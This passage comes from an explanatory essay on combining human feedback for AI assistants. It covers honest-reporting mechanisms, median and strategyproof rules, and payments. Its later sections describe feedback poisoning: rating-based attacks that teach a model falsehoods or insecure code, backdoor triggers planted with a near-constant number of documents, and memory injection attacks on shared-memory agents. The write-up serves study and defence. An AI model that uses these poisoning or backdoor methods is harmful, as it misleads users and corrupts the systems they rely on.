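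Suppose Chloe thinks there is a 50% chance that the client will send the report back, while Ana and Ben both say 0%. With $\eta$ at 0.5, Ana and Ben will lose half their weight if the client does send it back. Chloe's weight would then be a larger share of the total, so a good score is worth more to her in that case. She does best by stating about 53%. She gains very little by saying 53% instead of 50%, but honesty is no longer guaranteed to be the best policy.

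Freeman and colleagues' solution is to update the shares directly:

$$\pi_i^{t+1} = \pi_i^t\left[1 - \eta\left(\ell_i^t - \bar\ell^{\,t}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_i^t$ is person $i$'s share, and $\bar\ell^{\,t}$ is the average loss, weighted by the shares. People who do better than average gain exactly as much share as the others lose, so the shares always add up to 1 without a rescaling step that people could exploit. The regret is at most $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$. However, the proof covers only people who care about their share in the next round.

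*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) removes that restriction with a lottery. Before each new round, the system goes back over every past round, picks one person at random from each, and gives that person a penalty point with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\ell$, where $\ell$ was their loss in that round. It then follows whoever has the fewest points. An honest report minimises a person's chance of getting a point, so honesty is in their interest at any stage, as long as they treat the rounds as independent. However, regret grows roughly with $\sqrt{TN}$ instead of $\sqrt{T\ln N}$, which matters when many people give corrections.

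### Noisy answers and new colleagues

In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) extended their mechanism to cases where the revealed answers are sometimes wrong. If at most 5% of the answers are wrong, a labeler's most profitable report is within 5 percentage points of the truth, and the average regret rises by at most 0.1 per round.

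They also worked out how quickly a better-informed newcomer overtakes an established labeler. The number of rounds is at most about

$$\frac{\ln(w_{\text{old}}/w_{\text{new}})}{\alpha\,\Delta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between their average losses. Suppose a new colleague starts with a tenth of Ben's weight, and her average loss is lower by 0.32. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, which is roughly what the theory recommends for three people and 100 rounds, she overtakes him within 72 weeks. Starting her with the same weight as everyone else would be kinder, although it would also let a discredited user start afresh by opening a new account.

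In a further extension, the system asks only one labeler for reports in each round. The regret still grows with $\sqrt{T}$, but in the paper's simulations the system took much longer to identify the best labeler.

The 2026 paper also switched to questions that sensors or radio records can settle later, such as whether a road is congested or a radio channel is busy. In the main experiment, Hao and Duan trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to tell from radio measurements whether channels were in use. Over 20 rounds, their mechanism produced a more accurate model than every alternative they tried, including the median. This is better evidence than the earlier simulations, though the reports came from radio users' signal measurements rather than people's opinions about a piece of writing.

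### When nobody reveals the answer

Most corrections never get an official answer. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate people's reliability from their answers alone. Their method starts with a guess about how reliable each person is and uses it to work out which answers are probably right. It then re-estimates each person's reliability from how often they gave those answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

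In a simplified version with yes-or-no questions, person $i$ is right with probability $q_i$. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, the odds that "no" is right are

$$\prod_{i\ \text{said no}} \frac{q_i}{1-q_i} \;\times \prod_{i\ \text{said yes}} \frac{1-q_i}{q_i}$$

Judging people by how often they agree with each other works well if they are usually right and make independent mistakes. Two people who give the same answer are then probably both correct, so agreement is a sign of skill.

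It can go badly wrong when those assumptions fail. Suppose the assistant asks ten questions about what the client needs. Ana and Ben say "no" every time, and Chloe says "yes". The computer starts by assuming that each of them is right 70% of the time. That makes "no" 70% likely to be right, so it keeps Ana and Ben at 70% and cuts Chloe to 30%. On the next pass, it counts Chloe's "yes" as evidence for "no" because it now rates her as usually wrong. The probability of "no" rises to 93%, then to 99.95% on the third pass.

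The system now rates Chloe as almost certainly wrong about everything, although nobody has checked any of the answers. It would give her the same rating if she were the only one who had read the contract.

The method also gives people a reason to follow the majority. If five people all start at 70% and four say "no", the fifth gets 99% of the credit for a right answer by saying "no" and 7% by saying "yes". Hao and Duan use a similar example to show that such methods don't reward honesty.

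*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists several ways to reward honest answers without knowing the truth. One of them, the *Bayesian truth serum*, asks people for their own answer and for a forecast of how others will answer, then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people forecast. A minority opinion can do well under this rule. However, the rule rewards sincerity, so it can also reward people who are sincere but wrong.

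### Mistaking a minority for poor raters

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of using such methods to remove careless raters ("spammers") from opinion data. They used two datasets in which the original researchers had already identified the spammers, partly by attention checks. In one, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, judged whether 350 items were harmful. In the other, 207 online workers, 40 of them spammers, answered 16 questions about their work.

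The team ranked people by three reliability scores and removed the lowest-scoring ones. In the survey of workers, none of the scores ever classified people more accurately than assuming everyone was genuine. In the harm data, two of the scores did slightly better than that assumption, but only while they removed fewer than 10% of the raters. Beyond about 5%, removing more people moved the average answer away from the average of the genuine raters, and the methods were often removing people who disagreed.

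They also relied on a mistaken idea of how spammers behave. Most spammers answered much like everyone else, and the ones who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. Someone who clicks "No" on every question can agree with the majority more often than a thoughtful person with unusual views. Fleisig and colleagues recommend also using other evidence, such as the time spent on each answer and test questions with known answers.

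Another option is to allow more than one right answer. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) modifies an existing reliability model so that each group of raters has its own right answer to each question. The model then treats raters as unreliable if they disagree with their own group, rather than with the majority.

The new model was tested on simulated data with 150 raters, 20% of whom belonged to a minority. The two groups held different views on some questions, and some answers were random. Standard methods recovered the majority's views but got more of the minority's wrong as the share of divisive questions rose. The new model recovered most of both groups' views. Its estimates of how careful each rater was had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth, compared with 0.58 for the model it was based on. On real data, it improved predictions of how different groups would rate politeness but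 made no significant difference for offensiveness.

The method needs more ratings per question to recover the views of a smaller group. Five were enough to recover 92% of the minority's views when it made up 30% of the raters, but even 15 were too few when it made up 10%. The method can do little for Chloe, because she is a group of one and there is nobody to compare her with. Her consistency wouldn't prove much either, since the most recognisable spammers were also the most consistent.

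### Expertise that depends on the topic

A single weight per person also assumes that each person is equally reliable on every topic. Suppose Chloe has an average loss of 0.04 on questions about the client and 0.36 on questions about the budget, and Ben has the reverse. After 20 questions of each kind, their weights are equal. The assistant would then give their answers equal weight on every question, even though one of them is much more accurate on that topic.

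The system can solve this by keeping a separate weight $w_{i,k}$ for each person $i$ and topic $k$, and updating it only after questions on that topic. Chloe then has 97% of her and Ben's combined weight on client questions, and Ben has 97% on budget questions. The same change works in a Dawid-Skene model, where each person gets a separate reliability $q_{i,k}$ for each topic.

Keeping a separate weight for each topic slows learning, because what the assistant finds out about Chloe's knowledge of the client no longer helps it judge her budget estimates. With ten topics and one question a week, it would need almost four years to see 20 questions on each. Someone also has to define the topics. If they are too broad, they hide real expertise, and if they are too narrow, the assistant never has enough evidence. A compromise is to start each topic with the person's overall weight and adjust it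 as evidence on that topic accumulates. Hao and Duan leave a related problem, workers who can judge only some of the prompts, to future work.

### Could the corrector know the answer?

A person's past accuracy is little help if they couldn't see whether the system had succeeded. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied this with small language models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each model worked on tasks by day and trained an adapter at night on the attempts that a *judge* had accepted. The study included 127 of these runs, called lives, which lasted from a few days to a year.

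Most of the lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model had to find and buy what a user asked for. The first experiment compared four judges with a model that didn't learn. These are the average scores on a separate test after 14 days, out of 100:

| Who decided which attempts to learn from | Score |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | 42 |
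| The model itself | 27 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user's reaction | 23 |
| No learning | 14 |

The models that judged their own work improved for about a week and then got worse. The fifth kind of judge was a separate model that read the user's reaction and stayed fixed throughout each life. Its second version failed when the simulated user became more polite. Three of its five lives collapsed after the first night because the judge had counted polite messages, such as warm thanks for trying, as signs of success.

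A third version first asked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. It mistook only 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, down from 15.8%. Four of its five lives stayed close to the best possible judge for two weeks, then declined to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although few of their lessons were wrong. They were learning from only about two attempts a day, but Kongsilp could not establish whether this caused the decline.

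Across 97 of the two-week lives, the share of failures among a model's lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with its final score. Kongsilp points out that this is partly circular, since a model that has already collapsed mostly produces failed attempts, which then become its lessons. The first night gives cleaner evidence because the models started at about the same level. Among the 20 lives with the separate judge, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those finished at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one finished below 28, and it had never learned anything.

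These figures may exaggerate how fragile learning is in general. In WebShop, the models mainly learned to complete a purchase instead of browsing until time ran out, and a collapsed model had mostly stopped buying.

The WebShop user knew whether the purchase was right, but the customers in a second benchmark, τ²-bench, couldn't see the database that showed whether the work was done. The models in this benchmark handled customer service for airlines and shops. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their flights, then thanked it and left, although it hadn't completed the task. The judge correctly read the customer as grateful, and the model learned from the failure as if it were a success. Of the lessons that this judge accepted, 80% were failures that the customer had thanked the model for. The larger models' success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days.

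Accurate lessons weren't enough there either. Even when the true outcome was used for judging, the larger models' scores fell from 23% to 13%. About three-quarters of their lessons came from airline tasks, and the models improved on those tasks but got worse at the rest.

Kongsilp's study doesn't test whether a system can tell a reliable corrector from an unreliable one. Each WebShop model had a single simulated user. The τ²-bench models served 30 simulated customers a day, but their judge didn't record which customers had been right before. Such a record wouldn't have helped much, because the customers were sincere and shared a blind spot. A Dawid-Skene model would have made things worse by treating their agreement as evidence that the flights had been cancelled.

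An assistant should therefore record what a corrector could see as well as who they are. Chloe can tell immediately whether a report is clear, but she can't tell whether the auditors will accept it until they reply, so her approval before then shouldn't count as evidence of whether they will.

### Fact or taste?

Weighting people by accuracy is legitimate when a later event could show that one of them was wrong, and all of them would accept that result. "The auditors reject reports without a full account of methods" meets this condition, because the office can send a report without one and see whether the auditors reject it. Chloe's "I prefer 900 words" does not, because no later event could show that she was mistaken about her own preference. To score her accuracy, the assistant would have to treat someone else's preference as the right answer, so her score would measure only how closely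 her preference matched that person's.

A question about someone else's taste can be a question of fact. In Hao and Duan's 2024 design, labelers predict which reply customers will prefer. If the system serves those customers and they mostly agree, it makes sense to give more weight to the labelers who predict their preferences best. But the same formula would take away the say of labelers with unusual preferences if the labelers themselves are the people affected by the result.

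Many corrections combine a factual claim and a preference. Chloe may ask for 900 words partly because of the auditors and partly because she likes detail. The assistant should ask her which part of the request comes from the auditors, and use her record to decide how far to believe that part. For the rest, her preference should count the same as Ana's and Ben's, however often she has been right about the auditors.

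## Can a learning rule remove the reward for exaggeration?

Scoring people on accuracy can't keep them honest about their tastes. Suppose the assistant sets the report length to the average of the three requests, which is 450 words if everyone is honest. Chloe wants 900, so she asks for 2,250:

$$\frac{200 + 250 + 2250}{3} = 900$$

Chloe gets the 900 words she wants. Ana and Ben can respond by asking for 0 words, but Chloe can then ask for 2,700 and get 900 again. If the form accepts nothing above 1,500, they end up requesting 0, 0 and 1,500, and the report has 500 words because of the form's limit, not because anyone wants that length.

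### What the median costs Chloe

If the assistant uses the median instead, the report has 250 words whether Chloe asks for 900, 2,250 or a million, because Ben's request stays in the middle. If she asks for fewer than 250, the median falls and she is worse off. Similarly, Ana can't lower the median by asking for an even shorter report, and if she asks for more than 250 words, the median rises and she is worse off. Ben already gets the length he wants.

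The argument works for any odd number of people with single-peaked preferences. By misreporting, someone whose favourite lies above the median can only move the median down, and someone whose favourite lies below it can only move it up. Nobody can bring the median closer to their favourite this way, so the rule is strategyproof.

The median's drawback is that it ignores how far Chloe is from everyone else. Suppose the harm to each person grows with the square of the distance from their favourite. The median then does more total harm than averaging honest requests (425,000 against 305,000), but much less than averaging when Chloe exaggerates (912,500).

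An office that wants longer reports can add fixed votes before anyone makes a request. The economist Hervé Moulin analysed this method in 1980. With extra votes for 400 and 500 words, the median of all five votes is 400. People still gain nothing by exaggerating, although whoever chooses the fixed votes has a lot of influence.

### Why the median doesn't generalise

Length is a single scale, but reports also differ in tone, structure, caution and how much they explain. Even on length, a person's preferences may not have a single peak. Ana might want either a one-page summary for executives or a complete record for the archive, and have no use for anything in between.

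The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, from the 1970s, covers the general case. If voters may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win, the only strategyproof rule that picks a winner without using chance is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins. With only two options, majority voting is strategyproof because the only possible lie is to vote for the option you like less.

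A language model's replies are partly random, so its designers also need the version of the theorem for rules that use chance. Allan Gibbard proved that a strategyproof rule of this kind must be a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on only one voter or always chooses between the same two options.

The assistant could, for example, draw a name at random every week and write the report that person wants. This *random dictatorship* gives nobody a reason to lie, and the length still averages 450 words. But no report has 450 words, and the total squared distance averages 610,000, twice what it would be if the assistant averaged everyone's honest requests.

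### How one false preference can ruin a model

Kleine Buening and colleagues studied the same problem in RLHF. In their model, each of $k$ labelers compares $n$ pairs of replies. A labeler's reward for a reply is a weighted sum of the reply's features, and only the labeler knows the weights. Honest answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the true weights, while a strategic labeler answers as if their weights were different. Labelers care about what the trained model does, and the developer wants to maximise their average reward.

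One of the paper's examples can be applied to the office. Ana cares only about brevity and Chloe only about methods. A balanced report scores ½ on both features, and a terse one scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on methods. If both are honest, the balanced report wins with a total reward of 1, against ¾ for the terse one. If Ana pretends to dislike methods as much as she likes brevity, she appears to get nothing from the balanced report, so its total drops to ½ and the terse report wins. Ana's true reward rises from ½ to ¾, and Chloe's falls from ½ to 0. If Chloe's weights are slightly different, the same lie also works against the rule that protects the worst-off user.

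One labeler's exaggeration can eliminate nearly all the benefit to the group. Suppose nine out of ten labelers would each gain almost 1 from reply A, and the tenth would gain only 0.01 from reply B. Reply B also contains many exclamation marks, which nobody cares about. If the tenth labeler claims to care about exclamation marks nine times as strongly as each colleague cares about reply A, reply B can win. A developer could prevent this by scaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, but Ana's lie would still work because the terse report would beat the balanced one by 0.53 to 0.5.

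Kleine Buening and colleagues then proved that every strategyproof method, however much data it has, achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average reward in some situations. Their proof turns an election into a training problem by treating each candidate as a possible reply. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, so Gibbard's results apply to it.

To see where $1/k$ comes from, suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each get a reward of 1 from their own favourite format, 0.99 from a format they could share, and nothing from each other's favourites. The shared format would give them a total of 2.97. A dictator, whether fixed or drawn at random, always picks a personal favourite, for a total of 1. A rule that chooses between two fixed options does better only if one of them is the shared format. With 100 labelers and the same pattern of rewards, a dictator's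 choice would give about 1% of the possible total.

If everyone's favourite is worth 1 and nothing is worth less than 0, letting one person decide also guarantees $1/k$. No strategyproof method does better than this in the worst case. Doing better requires assumptions that rule out the worst case.

### Taking the median of people's weights

Kleine Buening and colleagues' own method, the *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, makes such an assumption. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeler's answers most probable. The method has four steps:

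1. Estimate each labeler's weights from that person's comparisons alone.
2. Around each estimate, mark out a region that very probably contains the weights the labeler is answering with.
3. Take one point from each region and find the median weight for each feature. Repeating this for every combination of points gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each way of behaving by its result under the least favourable of these medians, and choose the one with the highest score.

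The method assumes that the features are known, that rewards are weighted sums of them, and that the model can adjust each feature independently. If the weights were known exactly, the model would then turn each feature all the way up or down, depending on whether its median weight was positive or negative. This amounts to a majority vote on every feature, so Ana wouldn't gain influence by claiming to love brevity ten times as much as she does.

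The last assumption excludes the example with the shared format, which is how the method avoids the $1/k$ limit. Unfortunately, it also excludes a lot of ordinary writing, since a 200-word report has no room for a full account of methods. Suppose the assistant can write only the balanced report or the terse one, and three people have these true weights:

| | Brevity | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.4 |
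| Ben | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Chloe | 0.4 | 1 |
| Median | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Under the median weights, the balanced report scores 0.4 and the terse one 0.3. If Ana claims not to care about methods at all, the median weight on methods falls to 0.15, and the terse report scores higher, 0.3 to 0.275. Lying therefore raises her true reward from 0.7 to 0.75.

When the assumptions hold, a labeler can still gain a little by lying, up to a multiple of $\kappa\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons. The factor $\kappa$ is larger if the labeler's comparisons provide little information about some of the ways the model could behave. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the possible gain. Lying can help because estimates contain errors. When a labeler with a mild preference answers truthfully, the answers look almost random, and the estimated preference may have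 the wrong sign. Exaggerating the preference makes this error less likely.

The other guarantee concerns the average reward. Compared with the best possible model, the loss is at most roughly

$$\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}$$

if constants, logarithmic factors and a measure of how well the data covers the best behaviour are left out. The second term comes from errors in estimating the weights. To keep it the same size with ten times as many labelers, each of them has to make 100 times as many comparisons.

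The first term is the loss from using the median instead of the average. The formula implies that this loss vanishes as labelers are added, which is true if opinions are spread evenly around the average but not if they are lopsided. In the college-advice example, information about the Pell Grant helps only 20% of students. Its average effect is +3.2 points but its median effect is −1, so a median rule would leave the information out no matter how many students take part.

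### Can ordinary RLHF be strategyproof?

People have less room to exaggerate when they choose between two replies than when they give a number. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that nobody gains by lying if the system settles each pair of replies by a separate vote in which extra support never hurts a reply. The proof also assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features.

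Standard RLHF can have the same effect. This requires labelers who always choose the reply they prefer, and pairs that come up as often in training as in use. The trained model then benefits or harms each person exactly as much, on average, as a system that answers each question by picking a labeler at random and following that person's choice. Ana's lie no longer works, because she already votes for the terse report over the balanced one. Pretending to dislike methods would change only her votes on other pairs, where she would be voting against what she really wants.

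The conditions are demanding. The model has to choose each reply as often as the scores imply. If it always chose the higher-scoring reply, a narrow lead would become a certainty. Each labeler's share of the vote also can't depend on what they report. In a live assistant, users decide what to rate and how often, so Chloe could exaggerate by rating more replies instead of reporting a stronger preference.

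Random dictatorship can also perform very badly. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure a model's benefit relative to choosing between two replies by tossing a coin, and prove that there is no limit to how far random dictatorship can fall behind the best model. In the Pell Grant example, always including the information would bring an average benefit of 1.6 points over a coin toss. A model that followed a random student would include it only 20% of the time and do 0.96 points worse than the coin toss.

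Such lopsided cases didn't arise in the four sets of real preferences they examined, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model replies. In those sets, random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the possible benefit. But some of the 2,387 people who had compared language-model replies were still worse off than they would have been with a coin toss.

### Charging people for their influence

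Charging participants is another way around Gibbard's results, because the charge can make a lie cost more than it gains. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers several groups, such as hospitals or company departments, that pay a provider to train one model for all of them. Without charges, a group that places some value on every reply, but values some more than others, can always gain by understating the value of the reply it likes least.

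Their solution is to charge each group for the harm its participation does to the others:

$$p_i = W_{-i}(\text{best model without } i) - W_{-i}(\text{chosen model})$$

Here $W_{-i}$ is the total reward of everyone except group $i$, minus a penalty for changing the original model too much. Suppose we ignore that penalty, and that Ana cares only about brevity and Chloe only about methods. If Ana is honest, the assistant writes the balanced report, which Chloe would have chosen anyway, so Ana pays nothing and keeps her reward of ½. If she lies, she gets ¾ from the terse report but pays ½ for what Chloe lost, which leaves her with ¼.

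Sun and colleagues tested this with Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023, and two simulated groups. In one test, one group wanted harmless replies and the other wanted funny ones. A group got a model it liked better by overstating its size or by pretending to dislike what the other group wanted. Once the charges applied, a group did best by reporting honestly in every case they tried.

Calculating the exact charges requires an extra training run for each group, with that group left out. That is feasible for three departments but not for a million users. The provider can save money by reusing models from earlier stages of training, but then it loses the strict guarantee of honesty. The method works only if the goal is a sum of everyone's rewards, so it can't be used to protect the worst-off user.

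Payments suit hired raters better than ordinary users. A company already knows who its raters are and pays them. Most raters also don't have to use the model's answers, so a small bonus may outweigh any wish to steer it. Chloe reads the report every week, so she would need a much larger bonus. Charging her would mean billing a user for complaining and would give more influence to people who can afford the bill. Hao and Duan add that billing is complicated in practice.

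Research on incentives has mostly assumed professional raters, according to *Users as Annotators* (2025). For unvetted users, the paper proposes filtering and weighting their comparisons using the known difference in performance between two models. That may catch people who click carelessly, but a careful user could pass the check and still exaggerate on the questions that matter to them.

### Earning trust and then spending it

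Repeated feedback gives people new ways to manipulate a system. Even the median rule can fail if people want the system to use their own report, whatever number they give, as labelers do in the repeated setting that Hao and Duan analysed in 2024. They try to guess the middle and all end up reporting the same number, which may be far from what any of them believes.

Hao and Duan's own solution makes influence depend on past accuracy, so a person can build up influence by being accurate and then use it to lie. Suppose Chloe's forecasts have an average loss of 0.04 and Ana's and Ben's have 0.36. With $\eta$ at 0.5, Chloe has 95% of the weight after 20 weeks. She can then lie in the week that matters most to her. Even if she is as wrong as possible and her colleagues are exactly right, her share drops only to 90%. After four such lies in a row, she would still have more than half the weight.

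No method described here comes with a proof that people will be honest when they both plan ahead and care what the system does with their feedback. Komiyama and colleagues designed a lottery that copes with people who plan ahead, but they assume these people care only about being selected, not about what the system does with their forecast. Kleine Buening and colleagues study people who do care about the result but who give feedback only once.

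Online marketplaces have faced the same tactic. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), which simulates buyers and sellers with language models, uses the term *value imbalance* for a seller building a reputation through small sales and then cheating on a large one. The paper also includes *reputation lag*, the delay before a bad rating becomes visible. An assistant that learns after a month whether the client was satisfied has a similar delay, so Chloe could tell several lies before the first one affects her weight.

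One remedy is to limit how much influence a person can gain from a good record. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) describes a reputation system for the fact-checking programme on the social network X, where volunteers rate one another's notes. Raters gain influence if their past ratings, adjusted for political leaning, match the quality scores the system calculates from everyone's ratings. On 45 million real ratings, 98% of raters had between 0.48 and 1.45 times the standard influence. No rater in that range could do what Chloe does with 95% of the weight.

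Goyal and colleagues warn that someone could rate honestly for a while and then use the resulting reputation to rate a few targets dishonestly. They simulated groups of established raters who all marked good notes from the opposing political side as unhelpful. The squared change in the notes' scores was 8–39% smaller than in the standard system, so the reputations reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. The simulated attackers had ordinary records that they hadn't built up for the attack, so this was a mild test of the tactic.

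They suggest giving more weight to recent behaviour but leave that to future work. This would stop people from relying on an old record, though it would also help a dishonest rater regain influence sooner. An office could also count errors more heavily when the stakes are high, so that a lie about an important report reduces Chloe's influence by more than a few weeks of accurate forecasts can restore.

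### Do people really exaggerate to algorithms?

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats raters as strategic once they understand how a system combines their answers, and notes that the Borda count implicit in preference learning can reward misreporting. People may or may not act on that incentive.

The best evidence comes from music recommendations. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues had 750 people listen to songs on a custom player in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024). They told some participants that the algorithm learned mainly from likes and dislikes, and others that it learned from how long they listened. A third group got no explanation. The first group liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs and the second 6.4, although the player chose songs the same way for everyone.

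Half of the participants also expected personal recommendations at the end. They gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes on average than the others, skipped more songs early and spent less time on each one. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of all participants said they adapted their behaviour to algorithms in daily life. Some ignored songs they liked because they didn't want too many similar ones, and others kept separate accounts for different moods.

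The experiment shows that people change their feedback according to how they think an algorithm works. It doesn't show that they would exaggerate to get their way over someone else, because each participant's recommendations affected only that participant. Most of the changes were attempts to help the algorithm learn participants' tastes. What people heard about the algorithm also made no more difference to those who expected recommendations than to those who didn't, which fits the strategic explanation poorly. A direct test would give each group one shared result, using the average of members' requests in some groups and the median in others, and compare those requests with what members privately wanted.

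Keeping the rule secret is unlikely to prevent exaggeration. Participants who got no explanation gave about three more likes and dislikes than those who heard that listening time mattered, which suggests they had already assumed that likes count. Chloe may guess that the assistant averages requests and ask for 2,250 words even if it uses the median. A strategyproof rule can't make people honest if they don't know about it, so the assistant should tell her that asking for 900 words or 2,250 will produce the same report.

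## How far can a hostile minority steer a system that learns from feedback?

Chloe stops exaggerating when she's told it won't help, because she wants a report that suits her. A *hostile corrector* wants a result that harms other people, such as an assistant that sends clients false figures. Under the median, a saboteur has no reason to lie about length, but a sincere vote for a useless 5,000-word report still counts. Designers therefore have to limit the damage a few people can do, as well as remove the reward for lying.

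*Feedback poisoning* means giving false or malicious feedback to change what a system learns. It is easiest on subjects where honest people give little feedback, even if the system receives a lot of honest feedback overall.

### Two early chatbots

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist and abusive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users. But many of the worst posts came from a feature that made Tay repeat whatever a user typed, so they are weak evidence of what it had learned.

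Meta released BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 and collected ratings from the public. Within days, reporters found it repeating antisemitic conspiracy theories. Hostile ratings can't have caused those remarks, because Meta was saving the ratings for later training. But Meta's researchers had expected trolls. In a study of learning from a mix of trolls and helpful users, they found that judging each user across many messages worked better than judging each message separately.

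### What one user can teach with a thumbs-up

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tests poisoning by an attacker who can only write prompts and rate the answers. The model writes all the answers, so the attacker can't insert a false one into the training data, but can write a prompt that leads the model to give a true answer on some attempts and a false one on others. The attacker then approves the false answers and rejects the true ones. Training on these ratings makes the false answer more likely, and some of this effect carries over to ordinary questions.

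The researchers simulated this feedback and used it to train Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them poisoned. They used KTO, a training method that learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Before training, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 5% of two-option tests. Afterwards it chose the claim in 51%, or in 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the targeted question. Guessing would give 50%, so at 51% the model had stopped favoring the truth but barely favored the falsehood. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

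Poisoning with false financial news, such as a report of a stock market crash, worked better. After training, the model chose the false news in 81% of tests, and in 73% with only 100 poisoned items and 10,000 clean ones. It had already chosen the false news in 34% of tests before any poisoning, so part of the 73% reflects the model's own unreliability.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. With up to 5,000 training items and up to 40% of them poisoned, its answers about the animal and the news mostly reflected what it had learned before the attack. Even when half of 10,000 items were poisoned, only 16% of its answers contained the false content.

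Insecure code was the exception. When 200 of the 2,000 items were poisoned, 60% of the model's programs left out a check that protects a connection to a website. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it already knows how to do is easier than teaching it a new fact. If that is right, an office should worry more about an assistant picking up a bad habit, such as leaving out failed tests, than about it inventing a client.

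The training method also matters. With *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, the false claim about the animal appeared in 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to the earlier ones, but 11% is far below the earlier 65%.

DPO is still vulnerable to poisoning. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) studied *backdoors*, behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. They could poison DPO with 0.5% of the data, whereas methods based on PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, required at least 4%.

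*LLM Hypnosis* shows that ratings from one ordinary user can change what a model prefers to say. It doesn't show that one person could do this to a commercial chatbot, because the main results come from a single small model and companies may filter feedback in ways outsiders can't test.

### Why the number can matter more than the share

A larger system may be no harder to poison, even though each person's feedback makes up a smaller share of the total. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They hid poisoned documents in the training text to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The number of poisoned documents needed was nearly constant across model sizes.

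For every size of model, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data. Fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant, followed the same pattern. When the researchers taught an 8-billion-parameter model to answer harmful requests that included a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 items made little difference.

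A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose an assistant's existing knowledge of an obscure supplier is worth 50 honest ratings, and it gives the false answer with a probability equal to the false share of all ratings on that subject. After 200 hostile ratings, the probability is

$$\frac{200}{200 + 50} = 80\%$$

Another 10,000 ratings of answers about recipes and holidays don't change this, because those answers don't involve the supplier. But if 350 honest people also rate answers about the supplier, the probability falls to $200/600$, or 33%.

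Report length works differently because every request counts toward the same average. If 200 hostile requests for 5,000 words join 1,800 honest ones that average 300, the mean is 770 words. With 10,000 more honest requests, it falls to 378 words. The attackers' share matters here, so a larger user base does protect the system.

The trigger phrase in the experiments by Souly and colleagues is a more extreme case than the obscure supplier, because no clean document contained it. Their attackers also wrote whole documents, which a user who only rates answers can't do. In another experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. They didn't test whether backdoors planted in early training survive realistic safety training. The finding therefore doesn't mean that 250 people could change a chatbot's answer to a question that millions of others ask.

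### Poisoned notes in a shared memory

An attacker may need even less feedback to poison a written memory, because a single note can change an answer if the assistant retrieves it at the right moment. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested agents that shop online, search hospital records and answer exam questions. Each agent's users shared one memory, and the attacker could only send the agent ordinary messages. On average, 98.2% of attempts to plant a malicious record succeeded, and 76.8% of attacks misled the agent on later queries. A successful attack on the hospital agent would make it fetch the wrong patient's data.

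Those results may overstate the danger in a system that has been running for a while. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the hospital attack with an empty memory and with one that already held six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient. The genuine records cut the success rate from 62% to 7% for GPT-4o-mini and from 53% to 0% for Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama agent still accepted nearly all the poisoned instructions but followed the genuine examples. The test covered only one pair of patients and one question, but the result fits the pattern from training, where honest material on the same subject gives the most protection.

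Cleaning the memory helps less with subtle attacks. In *MemPoison* (2026), poisoned memories shifted the answers of ten undefended agents toward the attacker's target in 55% to 67% of cases. Sanitising the memories reduced this to 27% overall, but the figure ranged from 8% at the lowest difficulty level to 37% at the highest. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues gave each memory a trust score, but depending on the threshold, their filter could block every entry or miss subtle attacks.

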